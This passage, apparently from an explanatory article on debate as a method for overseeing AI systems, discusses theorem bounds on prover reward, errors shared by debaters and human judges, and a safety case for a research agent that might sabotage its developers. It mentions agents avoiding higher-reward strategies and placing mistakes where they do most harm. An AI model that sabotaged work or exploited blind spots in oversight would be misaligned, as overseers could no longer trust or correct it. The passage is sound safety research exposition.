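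A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The theorem now has two parts. For an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. And for any prover there is an estimator, needing not too much more computation, that holds the prover's average reward to

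P(prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small tolerance. This second part doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument costs usefulness rather than safety. Together they offer something close to an accuracy guarantee. If a prover facing such an estimator earns 95 per cent of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and η is negligible, then it must be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

The guarantee has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about 65,000-fold if the prover uses ten subclaims per round instead of five. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the correct answers, which they say nobody could do in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one as good.

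### An error that both debaters share

Suppose the prover and the estimator both mistake a glass copy for a diamond. The prover claims that the diamond is safe, and one of its subclaims is that the stone would pass a jeweler's test. The estimator gives that subclaim a probability of 95 per cent.

If the debate ends on this subclaim and the judge sends for a jeweler, the stone fails the test. A prover that had called the 95 per cent estimate too high would gain 0.95 points, and training would make the estimator less confident next time. But the prover believes the estimate. If it accepts the estimate, the protocol rewards neither side for that round, so the jeweler's verdict has no effect on their training. Training can correct the error only if the prover sometimes challenges estimates that it believes.

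If the judge only looks at the video and agrees that the stone would pass, training makes the problem worse. A prover would gain 0.05 points by calling the estimate too *low*, which pushes the estimator towards certainty.

Debate can correct an error that both debaters share if the error shows up in a claim that people can judge correctly, debates reach that claim often enough, and the prover tries challenging it. If the human judges share the error too, nothing in the protocol counteracts it. The theorem defines a correct answer as whatever a complete argument based on human judgment would establish, so if that judgment is systematically wrong, the theorem's "correct" answers are wrong too.

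Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat bad human judgment as one of the hardest parts of the problem. They were working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that:

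- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well;
- an agent that plays it well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases;
- continued training keeps the fraction below some limit ε while the agent is in use;
- an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere error counts as a failure and ε covers both terms of the error budget. This goal is more ambitious than eliciting what the model knows, and it needs stronger assumptions. They expect the judges' random mistakes to average out during training, but not mistakes from a shared bias. They also need evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, and they don't yet know how to get it. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into arguments, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments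 are promising. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind, though they hope better techniques will change this.

The final claim restricts the case to settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes its mistakes wherever they do most harm. If it takes 5,000 actions between checks and ε is 1 per cent, 50 of them could be bad. The developer must then show that no set of 50 actions, however well coordinated, could cause a disaster. This is plausible for the research agent, which works in an isolated data center that its developers regularly reset, but the SmartVault's owner can lose the diamond through one false answer.

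The proposal includes a stricter check for the research paper that the agent produces. Developers would use the paper only if it passed several debates in a row. If a flawed paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, only one in 1,000 would pass three. But a paper with a flaw that neither the debaters nor the judges could recognize would pass every debate.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases of this kind for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly tried to justify a system after building it. In the vault example, an engineer would start with what happens if the predictor's answer is wrong. The owner might insure the diamond or keep the hatch locked until a jeweler has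 seen the stone, and either precaution could make the predictor's accuracy much less important.

### When nobody can check the answer

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a thief has used physics that no human understands. Nobody can label or stage examples of such thefts, or find anyone who would recognize one. The table shows what remains of each guarantee in that case.

| Guarantee | What it offers | Available when humans cannot check the answer? |
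|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | The sensor readings allow only one answer | **Partly.** Engineers can rule out the substitutions they can think of |
| Calibration | Errors occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply | **No**, unless the answer comes to light later or the question resembles checkable ones closely enough |
| Abstention | Fewer false beliefs among the answers given | **No**, unless the model's confidence is calibrated on such questions |
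| Deference | A test of whether to use the model's probabilities for a decision | **Partly.** The test still applies, but the evidence for passing it must come from elsewhere |
| Independent checks | A proved formal statement, or agreement among several models | **Yes** for proofs, if people can tell what the statement means. **Partly** for agreement, since shared mistakes survive |
| Debate | A limit on the rate of wrong answers | **Partly.** People must be able to judge the final subclaims, and the error must show up in them |
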